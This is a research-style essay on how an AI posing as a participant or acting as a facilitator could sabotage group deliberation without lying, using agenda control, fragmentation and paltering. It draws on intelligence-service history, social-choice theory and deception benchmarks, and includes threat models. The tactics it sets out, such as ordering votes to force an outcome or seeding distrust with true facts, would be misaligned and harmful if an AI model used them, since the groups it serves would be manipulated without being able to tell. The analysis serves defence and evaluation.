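# How AI Could Sabotage Group Deliberation Without Lying: Threat Models, Evidence and Tests

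## What it means to sabotage a group's thinking without lying

Juries, company boards, expert panels and citizens' assemblies deliberate, which means their members exchange reasons and information before they decide. Epistemic sabotage means deliberately making such a group worse at finding out what is true or deciding what to do. The familiar method is to feed the group falsehoods, but a saboteur can also interfere with the discussion without saying anything false. AI systems that write, argue and summarise fluently could do this too, on their own initiative or on someone's behalf.

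In an invented case, seven people at a manufacturer meet to decide whether to approve an electric blanket for sale. An engineer knows that the control unit overheats if something covers it. The colleague who ran the home trials knows that a third of the users slept with the control unit under a pillow. Neither fact looks alarming alone, but together they should lead the group to reject the blanket. Another member, Dana, has a private stake in the launch and wants to stop the group from putting the two facts together.

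Dana never says anything false. She suggests starting with the warning label, since two drafts are ready and the printer is waiting. She points out that the technical and commercial people work faster in separate rooms, and once they have split up, she reminds each side of the time the other outvoted it. Whenever the argument about the label is nearly over, she makes an accurate point in favour of the losing draft. At five o'clock, seven tired people choose between the two labels. The blanket goes on sale without anyone having discussed the pillow and the control unit together.

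Dana began with agenda setting, which means influencing which questions a group considers, in what order, and between which options. By the end, "don't sell it" had dropped off the list of options, though nobody had argued against it. The separate rooms and the reminders produced fragmentation, which means splitting a group into parts that no longer share information, trust or a common question. Helping both labels was a way of manufacturing disagreement, which means creating or prolonging a dispute because you want the dispute and not its resolution. Intelligence services used such tactics on human groups long before language models existed. Sabotage is hard to define mostly because each tactic also has an innocent version. Meetings need an order of business, large groups need subcommittees, and somebody should speak up for the losing draft.

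### Lying, misleading and interfering

The philosopher Jennifer Saul defines lying strictly in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012). According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, her definition sets aside slips of the tongue, metaphor, hyperbole and irony. Otherwise, a person lies if and only if they say something they believe is false and take themselves to be in a "warranting context", where they guarantee the truth of what they say. Bill Clinton's 1998 statement that there "is" no improper relationship with Monica Lewinsky falls outside this definition. The affair had ended months earlier, so the present-tense statement was true, but many listeners took it to mean that there had never been an affair.

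Psychologists call it paltering when someone actively uses true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by omission, where the deceiver passively leaves someone's mistake uncorrected. In one of the paper's experiments, 550 online participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year, to a buyer who asks whether it has ever had problems. Some could either tell the truth or lie outright, while others could either tell the truth or palter by saying that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. The experimenters gave the lie an 80% chance of making the sale, the palter 60% and the truth 30%. Although the palter was less likely to make the sale than the lie, 71% of the people who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who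 could lie. Participants also rated the palter as much more ethical, which seems to account for the difference.

In the same paper's survey of 184 executives, 52% admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% admitted to outright lying. These figures need more caution than the paper's data on the car. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. Three of her co-authors state on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page that records who handled the paper's data, that she helped collect the survey data but had no part in collecting the data on the car.

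People mislead more readily when they can tell themselves that they told the truth. This finding is about human conscience and may not carry over to AI systems. Still, developers who penalise only a model's false statements would leave it free to mislead with true ones.

Saul denies that misleading is generally morally better than lying. She argues that a speaker is no less guilty because the listener drew the false inference, just as a mugger is no less guilty because the victim wandered carelessly into a dangerous street. Her reviewer is not fully persuaded, because a misled listener has to form the belief, whereas a mugging victim need not do anything. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Saul's case with that of Seana Shiffrin, who holds that lying is distinctively wrong. The committee has approved the same blanket whichever of them is right about the blame.

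Much of what Dana did interfered with the process of discussion, by changing who heard what, when, and in whose company, without lying or misleading. "Shall we start with the label?" asserts nothing, so it cannot be a lie on Saul's definition, and it need not give anybody a false belief. The missing fact will correct a misled listener's false belief, but after interference every member may believe only true things and the group may still decide badly because nobody has put those things together. One remark can both mislead and interfere. "They outvoted you last spring" might convince the engineers, wrongly, that the commercial side is hostile, or it might simply stop them from walking down the corridor to talk.

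### When the speaker is an AI posing as a person

Suppose now that Dana is an undisclosed AI participant, a system that joins the discussion while the others take it for a human colleague. One could object that this Dana lies with every message. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, and it lists undisclosed AI-generated content and concealed provenance as deception by omission. By that standard, an AI posing as a person deceives the group about its identity even if everything it says about blankets is true.

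The objection is correct, so "without lying" here has to mean only "without false claims about the matter under discussion."

Sometimes an AI misleads a group about who is speaking. If it reports that it slept under the blanket for a month without trouble, it has made a false claim about the evidence, which is an ordinary lie. Five accounts under one operator are a harder case, because each may offer a sound argument and say nothing false about the blanket. Together they suggest that five people reached the same view independently, and a group that considers how many people hold a view will treat this as evidence. The remedy is to verify the participants, not to check their arguments. An AI can also sabotage a group without a disguise. One that openly served as the group's facilitator, summarising, prompting and ordering the discussion, could have done everything Dana did to the agenda.

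### Sabotage, advocacy, dissent and obstruction

Sabotage differs from more respectable behaviour in its aim, its concealment and its effect on the group's ability to decide.

| Behaviour | What the participant wants | Does the group know? | Effect on the group's ability to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advocacy | A particular decision | Yes | Usually helps, if other views get a hearing |
| Dissent | An answer to an objection, or a change of conclusion | Yes | Slows the group and may correct it |
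| Open obstruction | Delay, or no decision | Yes | Blocks the group, which can see who is blocking and change its rules |
| Sabotage | A worse-informed decision, or none | No | Damages the group, which cannot tell why |

None of these criteria works alone. Aim is the obvious one and the hardest to apply. Philosophers of science ran into this difficulty when they tried to say what was wrong with the tobacco industry's long dispute over smoking and cancer. One proposal was to discount dissenters with money at stake. According to Furman's review, *The Fight against Doubt* (de Melo-Martín and Intemann, 2018) rejects this rule because it would also exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry. Looking for bad faith instead does not help much, because researchers have many motives and outsiders can rarely see them. Even someone who wants a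 meeting to fail may raise an objection that deserves an answer.

A definition of sabotage based on concealment alone would include voters in a secret ballot, anonymous reviewers and every negotiator who keeps a lowest price private. Concealment still matters because people defend themselves better against what they can see. In the experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants shifted their beliefs less when an interface disclosed an AI agent's manipulative tactics. They then rated the agent as much less ethical and reliable, while their ratings of its competence fell less.

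Effect alone can't define sabotage either, because good dissent also takes up a group's time. The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers was a marginal view that unsettled a working consensus, and it was right. Honest people also do damage by accident. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, a lecture on statistics, Saul (2021) imagines a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling but forgets that tests are in short supply. She also describes a real case. In 2006 the political scientist Walter Mebane wrote that a test based on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in certain sets of numbers, was worth taking seriously as a check for election fraud. In 2020 other people used his remark and accurate vote totals to argue that Joe Biden had stolen the election, but the version of the test they relied on does not work for precinct-level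 totals.

Some philosophers would drop aim from the definition. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, proposed jointly sufficient conditions for harmful dissent, including that wrongly rejecting the accepted view would have severe consequences and that the dissenting research breaks accepted standards. A later reply, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, locates the harm in skewed science that reaches the public effectively, and treats outside agendas as neither necessary nor sufficient. This seems right to me for measuring harm, since a clumsy chair can ruin a meeting as thoroughly as a malicious one.

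[Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "For measuring harm this seems right: a clumsy chair can ruin a meeting as thoroughly as a malicious one."]

However, a clumsy chair needs training, while a saboteur needs to be removed, so the definition of sabotage has to include aim even where the measurement of harm leaves it out. Dana's case also shows that the damage need not be the final goal, since she made the committee worse at its job because she wanted a launch.

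How someone runs a process is often better evidence of their aim than what they say about their motives. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), describes an industry researcher who fed ladybugs genetically modified corn and found that nearly all of them died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and judged the corn safe. Miller's rule is that nobody should knowingly set standards that make some results almost impossible to reach, and an agenda with no place for "don't sell it" breaks the same rule. For AI systems, Shi and colleagues look for functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading people as a way to advance it, and selects outputs on that basis. One test is to change the incentive. If an AI Dana stops defending the losing label once it gains nothing from the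 launch, its earlier concern was probably not about labels.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a description of who could cause a harm, what access and abilities they would have, what steps they would take, and what would stop or reveal them. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares threat modelling to NASA's work on how a space mission could fail. The engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention, and do not have to show that any of them will happen. Bales also states the assumptions about the future on which his conclusions depend.

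In the blanket example, the actor might be a supplier with a financial stake in the launch. Its access might come through an AI note-taker that drafts the agenda and carries summaries between the two rooms. The note-taker would need to follow seven people's positions through an afternoon and choose a true remark to make at the right moment. It would take the same steps as Dana. A rule that all members report what they alone know before anyone discusses options would probably stop the plan, and a log of who proposed each agenda change might reveal it.

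This kind of access is plausible. *Agora* (2026) cites a list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from helping with the agenda to drafting consensus statements. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes, as a safeguard, that the AI should never make judgments or generate conclusions on the participants' behalf. The rule is sensible, but an AI facilitator could follow it exactly and still choose what the group discussed first.

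### Why fact-checks and honesty tests miss this harm

Fact-checkers usually examine claims one at a time. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that unflagged, vaccine-sceptical Facebook posts did 46 times as much to discourage COVID-19 vaccination as posts that fact-checkers had flagged (Penn Engineering, *Reexamining Misinformation*). The unflagged content was less persuasive per view, but far more people saw it (MIT Sloan, 2024).

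Better checking can catch some misleading arrangements of true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed AI agents truthful posts in a chosen order. Twelve of fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the unsupported rumours that the posts hinted at. A monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported the conclusion raised the accuracy of the agents' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. But such a monitor can't check a proposal to discuss the label first, because the proposal contains no conclusion.

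Honesty tests have a similar limit, because they compare what a speaker asserts with the facts or with what the speaker believes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines an index as one minus the absolute correlation between the probability a model gives a statement and whether the model then asserts it. An AI Dana that asserted only what it believed would score near zero, which indicates that claims track beliefs, and the index would ignore its questions and proposals. Of the 50 deception benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test fabrication, nine test omission and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. To detect what happened to the committee, an evaluator would have to compare its decision with what the seven members could have worked out from the facts they held between them.

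## What intelligence services did to divide and stall groups

Intelligence services have tried to do to real groups roughly what Dana did to her committee, and some of their records are now public. The best are an American sabotage manual from 1944 and the records of the FBI's COINTELPRO, the East German Stasi's "Zersetzung" and a British online unit called JTRIG. They show fairly clearly what the agencies tried, but much less clearly whether it worked. The agencies also relied heavily on forged letters and false rumours, so only part of this history is relevant to sabotage without lying.

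### The wartime manual

In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, produced the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual*, a guide to getting ordinary people in enemy-held Europe to damage the Axis war effort with whatever they had to hand. Most of it concerns machinery, fuel and tyres, but the OSS also wanted people to make bad decisions on purpose, be uncooperative, and get their colleagues to join in.

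Eight suggestions in the US Office of Strategic Services' 1944 Simple Sabotage Field Manual concern meetings. The saboteur should insist on going through channels, make long and frequent speeches, and send everything possible to a committee, preferably a large one. He should raise irrelevant issues, haggle over the wording of minutes and resolutions, and try to reopen whatever the last meeting settled. He should also urge caution and question whether the group has the authority to decide.

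None of these tactics requires saying anything false. The OSS was willing to use lies, and elsewhere in the manual it wanted barge crews to spread false rumours about the waterways and callers to report fires and air raids that weren't happening. Lies were probably unnecessary in meetings. The OSS advised saboteurs to choose acts that many people could have committed or to have a plausible excuse ready, and someone who makes a long speech about procedure already has a plausible excuse.

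The CIA declassified the manual in 2008. Its list of meeting tactics now circulates mostly as a joke about office life, because most people who behave this way in meetings aren't saboteurs.

The OSS manual is a plan and doesn't describe any case of sabotage from start to finish. The OSS wrote that simple sabotage was already happening throughout Europe, but it gave no count of stalled meetings. It planned to spread its suggestions through leaflets, radio and trained agents, and accepted that it could not closely control the people who followed them. It also proposed contriving statements that praised sabotage as effective, to keep saboteurs motivated, so any wartime success stories deserve some suspicion.

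### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran secret programmes to disrupt domestic political groups. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church later studied more than 20,000 pages of the Bureau's documents and questioned many of the agents involved. The committee's report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), describes five sets of targets: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar organisations, black nationalists, and the student and anti-war New Left. The FBI applied these labels loosely, and put Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the black nationalist "hate groups".

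Agents proposed 3,247 actions and headquarters approved 2,370, more than half of them against the Communist Party. About 28% of the Bureau's efforts aimed to turn members of a group, or groups that might have become allies, against each other.

Some of these actions needed no false statement. American Communists argued over Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 denunciation of Stalin, and the FBI planned to use its informants in the party to exploit the argument. In 1958 the Bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told the Attorney General that informants had engaged in controversial discussions, and that bitter debates, suspicion and jealousy had followed. The informants hid who they worked for, but they could inflame the dispute just by voicing opinions that other members already held.

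The Bureau also anonymously sent the party's Jewish members press clippings about the Soviet Union's mistreatment of Jews. In New Haven, an informant joined a heated conversation among members of a target group, took one side to raise the tension, and left when the members started hitting each other.

In San Diego, the FBI targeted a military draft counsellor at the Message Information Center. By coincidence, he had been present when federal agents arrested one man for violating the draft law, and had visited a "crash pad" just before they arrested another. The Bureau had a real informant suggest at a Center meeting that it was "strange" that both arrests came so soon after the counsellor learned where the men were. The local FBI office later reported that members of the Center and related groups across the area had completely ostracised him.

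As far as the Committee's account shows, the informant stated no false facts. The arrests had happened, and the timing was right. The person who was actually informing on the members used paltering to make them distrust a loyal colleague. The account ends with the ostracism, so it doesn't show whether the Center gave worse advice afterwards or whether anyone worked out what had happened.

Much of the rest of COINTELPRO relied on plain lies. Before the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago, the FBI filled in 217 forms offering housing to demonstrators, using invented names and addresses, and people made long, useless journeys looking for the addresses. Agents forged letters between rival groups and wrote to activists' spouses alleging affairs. They also falsely labelled Black Panthers as police informers, in a movement where members had killed suspected informers. A senior official testified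 that as far as he knew nobody had died as a result, and that this "just happened that way" when asked whether it was luck or planning.

For at least two years, the FBI put the name of the Committee for Expansion of Socialist Thought in America, an organisation with no members, on newsletters attacking the Communist Party from the "Marxist right". A reader who found every criticism fair would still have been wrong to think that a group of socialists shared it.

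The FBI judged these actions by asking its own field offices for results, usually every ninety days. Headquarters told the offices to claim credit when they were unsure whether an action had caused an outcome, and it often gave commendations or bonuses to agents who reported success. Even so, the offices reported results for only 527 actions, or 22% of those approved. The true rate could be lower, because offices were told to claim doubtful successes, or higher, because they would not always see what an anonymous letter had done.

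The FBI also applied a loose standard for what counted as a result. In one case it used anonymous phone calls to newspapers to get a university to cancel a lecture. The organisers won in court and the lecture went ahead, but headquarters still commended the field office because the organisers had paid legal fees and received bad publicity.

Officials who worked on the Klan thought the programmes against it had been very effective, but none of the witnesses thought the New Left programme had generally worked. George Moore, who supervised the programmes against the Klan and black nationalists, hoped that the FBI had helped to stop black groups from joining forces. He told the Committee that "maybe we just gave it a nudge", and he could not separate the FBI's contribution from the groups' own "ineptitude".

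### Zersetzung

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, made dividing its opponents official doctrine. According to LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), a text from the Brandenburg state commissioner for the legacy of the communist dictatorship, the West was watching the regime more closely by the mid-1970s, and the regime wanted its repression to look less public and less brutal but had no intention of giving it up. The Stasi adopted a method it called Zersetzung, which means something like "decomposition". The Stasi's definition of the method begins with provoking, exploiting and deepening differences among its opponents.

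The Stasi set out its rules in the *Richtlinie zur Entwicklung und Bearbeitung Operativer Vorgänge (OV)* (1976), usually known as Directive 1/76. The directive's methods included keeping groups busy with their own internal problems, which a skilled informer could do without lying. Another was ruining people's reputations by mixing true, checkable details with invented ones that were believable and hard to refute. A fact-checker who confirmed the true details would have made the invented ones more convincing.

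The Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of the ministry's files, describes the fixed order that cases followed. A case usually began with a tip that someone had broken East German law, which often meant a political rule. Officers then investigated the suspect, gathered information about family, friends and colleagues, and used it to draw up a plan of measures. They turned to Zersetzung above all when an arrest would have been tactically awkward. The Stasi had its informers watch suspects at work, at home and in their free time, make it easier to bring in more informers, and pull people out of "hostile" groups.

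Pechmann (1986), in a thesis for the Stasi's own college, warned that there was no recipe for Zersetzung, because each measure depended on the available information, the situation and the target's character. For measures in private life, officers were to look for openings in the target's family and finances. The resulting troubles would keep the person away from politics and leave them in an unstable state of mind, which would create opportunities for further measures.

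The Stasi evidence only weakly supports the idea of sabotage without lying. The Stasi often aimed to fragment groups, and some of its methods needed no false claims, but it also used rumour and forgery freely and had the power of a police state behind it. Stirring up an argument in a church reading group is different when the members know they could lose their jobs or go to prison. The Stasi also judged its own success, by whether its opponents became divided and inactive, which could happen because a measure had worked or because people were frightened.

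### JTRIG

The Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group, or JTRIG, belonged to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and worked entirely online. The public learned of it in 2014 from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The fullest account is *Behavioural Science Support for JTRIG's Effects and Online HUMINT Operations* (Dhami, 2011), which The Intercept (2015) published. ("HUMINT" is intelligence gathered from people.) Dhami, a psychologist, interviewed 22 of the unit's staff and seven GCHQ colleagues who supported them.

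JTRIG then had about 120 staff. Its targets included Iran's nuclear programme, the government of Zimbabwe, the Taliban, card fraudsters and people who traded images of child abuse. Staff described all of these operations in the same terms, as efforts to discredit, delay, disrupt and promote distrust. They set up online groups to encourage discussion of a chosen topic, and ran invented personalities who agreed with each other. Some methods used false content, such as spoof emails and magazines with inaccurate information, while others used true content, such as giving people access to material that their government had censored.

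JTRIG's training slides, *The Art of Deception* (2014), also include a diagram of "fracture points", which lists forces that pull a group apart, including existing divisions, competition and ideological differences. An article reposted in RealKM's *Britain's Twitter troops have ways of making you think* describes the slides as light on practical guidance and compares them to a keen doctoral student's summer project. The slides are better evidence that the unit was interested in dividing groups than that it was skilled at doing so.

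In an operation called Rolling Thunder, GCHQ's JTRIG unit targeted Anonymous, a loose network of activist hackers who sometimes knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic. GCHQ's *Hacktivism* (2014), a set of conference slides from 2012, contains logs of undercover agents talking to hackers. According to East Idaho News' *British Intelligence Targets Hacker Group 'Anonymous'*, which draws on NBC's reporting, JTRIG flooded the network's chat rooms to keep users from talking to each other. It also contacted participants by email, Facebook and other means to warn them that flooding websites was illegal. By JTRIG's own count, 80% of the people it contacted had left the chat rooms a month later.

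The warning was true, though the unit that sent it had just carried out such an attack itself. The 80% figure is hard to interpret. People who left may have given up hacking or moved to another chat room, and Dhami lists such displacement among the risks that staff identified. There is also no comparison group to show how many users would have left in an ordinary month, or whether the warning or the attack drove them away. Gizmodo's *British Spies Have Hacked Anonymous With DDoS Attacks* reports that the operation also cut off political dissidents who had done no hacking.

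Rolling Thunder was unusual in having any figure for its success. From what staff told Dhami, there was "little routine, formal measurement" of success. Staff could suggest things to count, such as video views or an alias's friends, but she noted that some of these were only indirect signs of success. She also noted that staff gave little thought to how long any effect lasted.

### Which tactics needed a falsehood

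The table sorts the main tactics by whether they needed a false claim about the matter under discussion. Nearly all of them hid something, usually who was speaking or why.

| Tactic | Agency | False claim needed? | What the group did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long speeches, large committees, reopened decisions | OSS (recommended) | No | The speaker's aim |
| Inflaming a real dispute by taking a side | FBI | No | The speaker was an informant |
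| Sending true news reports to stir resentment | FBI | No | Who sent them, and why |
| Pointing to true facts that make a loyal member look like an informer | FBI | No, but it creates a false belief | The speaker was the informant |
| Publishing criticism under an invented organisation's name | FBI | Not about the issue | The organisation had no members |
| Running online personalities who support each other | JTRIG | Not about the issue | They belonged to one operator |
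| Mixing true and invented details to ruin a reputation | Stasi | Yes | Which details were invented |
| Forged letters, fake addresses, spoof emails | FBI, JTRIG | Yes | The message was a fake |

The evidence is thinnest for the tactics that needed no false claim. The OSS left advice but no record of results, and the FBI's examples are mostly short reports from the office that ran the operation. These agencies were also free to lie and did so constantly. Perhaps they had no reason to hold back, but lying also had a practical advantage, because an agent who can invent a betrayal doesn't have to wait for a suitable fact. The San Diego informant could work with the truth only because the counsellor had twice been in the wrong place, and the informants in the Communist Party had Khrushchev's speech to argue about. A saboteur who sticks to true statements has to find a quarrel or coincidence that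 already exists, which makes knowledge of the group more valuable.

### Whether it worked

To show that an agency broke a group, a researcher needs records of how the group was doing before, during and after the interference. Such records are rare, as the political scientist Christian Davenport points out in *How Social Movements Die* (2014). Scholars also prefer to study movements that succeeded, so those that collapsed get too little attention.

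Davenport found unusually full records for the Republic of New Africa, a black nationalist group that wanted to secede from the United States. He compared the records that Detroit, state and federal authorities kept on the group with the group's own documents. *Killing Social Movements from the Outside or the Inside*, a chapter of the book, describes several signs that a movement is dying, including the loss of core members, a sharp fall in activity and a fundamental change in its demands. A group can therefore keep meeting after it has largely stopped being a movement.

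Davenport concludes that outside pressure and internal weakness affect each other. He argues that a group recruits, motivates and calms its members according to what it expects the government to do, while the government tries to disrupt those efforts. The Church Committee describes something similar among the Black Panthers. In early 1969 the party was purging its ranks. It had good reason to look for informers, and had expelled some real police informants. FBI headquarters told its offices to use the purge to spread more suspicion about senior members.

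Davenport's study is the best independent evidence here, but it follows one organisation, and the authorities acted against it openly as well as covertly, so the study can't show what informants would have achieved by conversation alone. An agency's persistence is also weak evidence that its methods worked, because governments kept using repression without reliable evidence that it was effective. *The States Must Be Crazy* (Davenport and Loyle, 2012) summarises forty years of research as finding that dissent always increases repression, while repression has varied effects on dissent.

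Groups also fall apart without outside interference. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division, told the Church Committee that the Communist Party's membership fell steadily through the 1960s. The FBI was attacking the party throughout, but the party was also dealing with Khrushchev's speech and an ageing cause. When membership dropped below a certain figure, Hoover had the numbers classified. Sullivan believed he did this to protect the Bureau's budget.

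East Germany provides evidence from a whole population. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) asked whether places with more Stasi informers had less trust after reunification. The Stasi might have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful, so the economists compared places on either side of internal administrative borders, where people lived in similar conditions but under different parts of the Stasi's organisation. They combined this with a statistical technique, instrumental variables, to isolate the differences in informer numbers that came from how the Stasi was organised rather than from what local people were like.

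They found that a higher density of informers led to persistently lower trust, both in other people and in institutions. This is good evidence that covert informing can do lasting social damage, and it doesn't rely on the Stasi's own assessment of its work. However, the study measures how many informers there were, not how many quarrels they started, and most of an informer's work was reporting. Some of the damage may also have come later, when East Germans gained access to their files in the 1990s and learned which friends had informed on them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a well-placed true remark can ruin a meeting.

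The surviving files also have gaps. The Stasi destroyed some of its records as the regime collapsed, and public knowledge of JTRIG depends on which documents Snowden took and which of those journalists published. Even the Church Committee could not be sure it had seen everything. A late search of the FBI's field offices turned up five more operations, and the Bureau had more than 500,000 other case files that might have contained records of similar actions. The operations most likely to be missing are successes that nobody noticed and failures that nobody wrote up.

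### What it cost

The agencies needed people more than any other resource. Moore told the Church Committee that the FBI had done better against the Klan than against black nationalists because it had more informants in the Klan who could act. He thought an agency needed good intelligence about a group before it could spread distrust there, and that the FBI had started late against the black nationalists and spent its time catching up. Informants were also easy to lose. Trials of Communist leaders and related proceedings had exposed more than a hundred informants by 1956, which was one reason the FBI started COINTELPRO.

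The Stasi operated on a far larger scale. By 1989 it had about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. Most of them worked on things other than Zersetzung, but Zersetzung depended on their knowledge of who was short of money, whose marriage was in trouble and who resented whom.

JTRIG was short of labour even though it didn't need anyone in the room. Staff told Dhami that it was hard to maintain more than two or three convincing aliases at once. When someone went on leave, a colleague had to learn the alias from old conversations, which was slow and did not clearly show quirks such as the character's grammar. The unit had too few advisers in Russian, Arabic and Pashto. Staff struggled to write like people of another age or background, and targets grew suspicious when an alias who supposedly lived nearby could never meet, or could not chat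 live in the right language.

Some of JTRIG's staff also worried about the ethics of so much deception, and the OSS expected its volunteers to need pressure and reassurance because "purposeful stupidity is contrary to human nature". Review took time too, since FBI headquarters had to approve each action and a panel that included legal advisers examined JTRIG's operations. Neither review system protected the targets much, but both required several people to agree before anything happened.

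AI might make much of this work easier, especially keeping up aliases, remembering old conversations and writing in another language or style. It may help less with gaining access. The San Diego operation took one short remark, but the FBI first needed to know where the counsellor had been on two particular days and to have someone at the meeting whom the others trusted.

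## How choosing the questions and their order decides the outcome

Dana began by suggesting that the committee start with the label. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of move for decades, mostly in legislatures, and have worked out when the person who arranges the questions can also pick the answer. They proved these results mathematically, so the results don't depend on an agency's account of its own success, but the proofs rest on assumptions, some of them strong.

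### Three voters and a cycle

Suppose three members of the blanket committee have three options: sell the blanket now (x), redesign the control unit and sell next year (y), or drop the product (z). The first member prefers x, then y, then z. The second prefers y, then z, then x. The third prefers z, then x, then y, because she thinks a redesign would cost more than the blanket could ever earn.

Two of the three members prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever the group picks, two members would prefer another option.

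If the group votes on two of three options and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can get any result by choosing the order.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if members vote honestly | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| y against z | Winner against x | x | z |
| x against z | Winner against y | y | x |
| x against y | Winner against z | z | y |

When members vote honestly, the option that the chair holds back until the second vote always wins. She never has to argue for it.

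Strategic voting changes which option wins under each order, but the order still decides the result. In the first row, members who look ahead know that y would lose to x in the second vote, while z would beat x. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and z, and the second member, who likes y best, votes for z to avoid x. A chair who chose this order to get x gets z instead. She could still get x by using the order in the second row, but she would need to know whether members would vote strategically as well as what they wanted.

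Cycles may be uncommon in practice. If three people rank three options at random, a cycle occurs one time in eighteen, and the chance rises with more people or more options. But real preferences aren't random. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) cite several authors who argue that real cycles are rare, though they add that this is not fully accepted in the field. They also studied thirteen public issues, and on each, some option beat or tied every other, both before and after people discussed the issue.

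An option that beats each of the others will win in any order, so a chair can't defeat it by rearranging the votes, but she can still leave it out. A majority that preferred "don't sell" to both of Dana's labels would have won in any order, provided that somebody put "don't sell" to a vote.

### McKelvey's theorem

Cycles are much harder to avoid when a proposal has several parts that can vary separately, such as a budget with a figure for each department. Suppose departments A, B and C share 100, starting at 33, 33 and 34, and A's head chairs the meeting. She proposes 50, 50 and 0, and A and B vote for it. She then proposes 75, 0 and 25, which A and C support. Her last proposal is 98, 1 and 1, which A and B support because it gives both of them more than the previous one. B's share has fallen from 33 to 1, although B voted for two of the three proposals.

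McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved a general version of this for proposals that vary along two or more dimensions and voters who each prefer whatever is closer to their own ideal point. Unless some proposal can survive a vote against every other, which almost never happens, a series of majority votes can lead from any starting point to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. He also noted that such a series can even end in an outcome that everyone likes less than some available alternative, which a lobbyist would rarely want but a saboteur might.

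*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out what the chair needs for this to work. She must know every voter's preferences. The voters must consider each proposal without looking ahead, and must vote for a change even when they barely prefer it. She must also be free to make any number of proposals, however different from each other, and to introduce the existing situation at the start of the voting. British and American parliamentary procedure normally introduces it last. Under that rule A's scheme fails, because B and C would both vote to go back to 33, 33 and 34.

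Even a chair with all these advantages may need an implausibly long agenda. Feld and colleagues draw every line that has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, then find the smallest circle that touches all of those lines. They show that each successful proposal can be farther from the circle's centre than the previous one by at most twice the circle's radius. If the radius is 1, a chair who wants to move the group from 5 units out to 25 units out has to win at least ten rounds of voting. To gain the full 2 units in each round, she would also have to move the group from one side of the issue to the other every time. Feld and colleagues expect the circle to be small in most real groups, and a committee would probably notice ten such reversals in one afternoon.

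### A chair who adapts as she goes

A chair who has to announce her whole agenda in advance has even less control when voters look ahead. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that she then cannot reach any outcome that the starting position "covers". Option A covers option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B.

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. In their example, the group starts at z, and a non-voting chair likes w best, then x, then y, then z. From best to worst, the first voter ranks the options z, w, x, y, the second x, y, z, w, and the third y, z, w, x. All three voters prefer the starting option, z, to the chair's favorite, w.

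With a fixed agenda, the best the chair can get is x. If she can adapt the agenda, she gets w in three rounds by proposing y, then x, then w, even though the voters foresee this. In the first round, the first and third voters accept y because they know that if they refuse, the chair will use the remaining two rounds to reach x, which they like even less than w. The three can't agree to stay at z, because in the last round the second and third would break the agreement and vote for y. They end up with w, which all three like less than z, where they started.

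This works from any starting point only if every outcome except the chair's favourite has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that this condition almost always holds when proposals vary along three or more dimensions, or when the chair can attach payments to them. The chair also needs a deadline, because she has much less power in related models where the group can reopen the matter indefinitely. Ali and colleagues therefore conclude that she gains by "inventing excuses" to set an end date.

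This result matters more for AI than the older ones do, because an AI facilitator that picks the next question after reading the last exchange is much more like the adaptive chair than like a chair who circulates an agenda the day before.

### The take-it-or-leave-it offer

A proposer can also exploit a group whose majority preferences contain no cycle. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants the largest possible budget and can put a single figure to the voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official doesn't control.

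Suppose the median voter wants to spend 50, with half of the other voters wanting less and half wanting more. The fallback is 20, and every voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The median voter will therefore accept any amount between 20 and 80, because it is closer to 50 than the fallback is. The official proposes 79. The median voter and everyone who wants to spend more than she does vote yes, and the proposal passes. A majority would have preferred 50 to 79, but the official did not offer 50.

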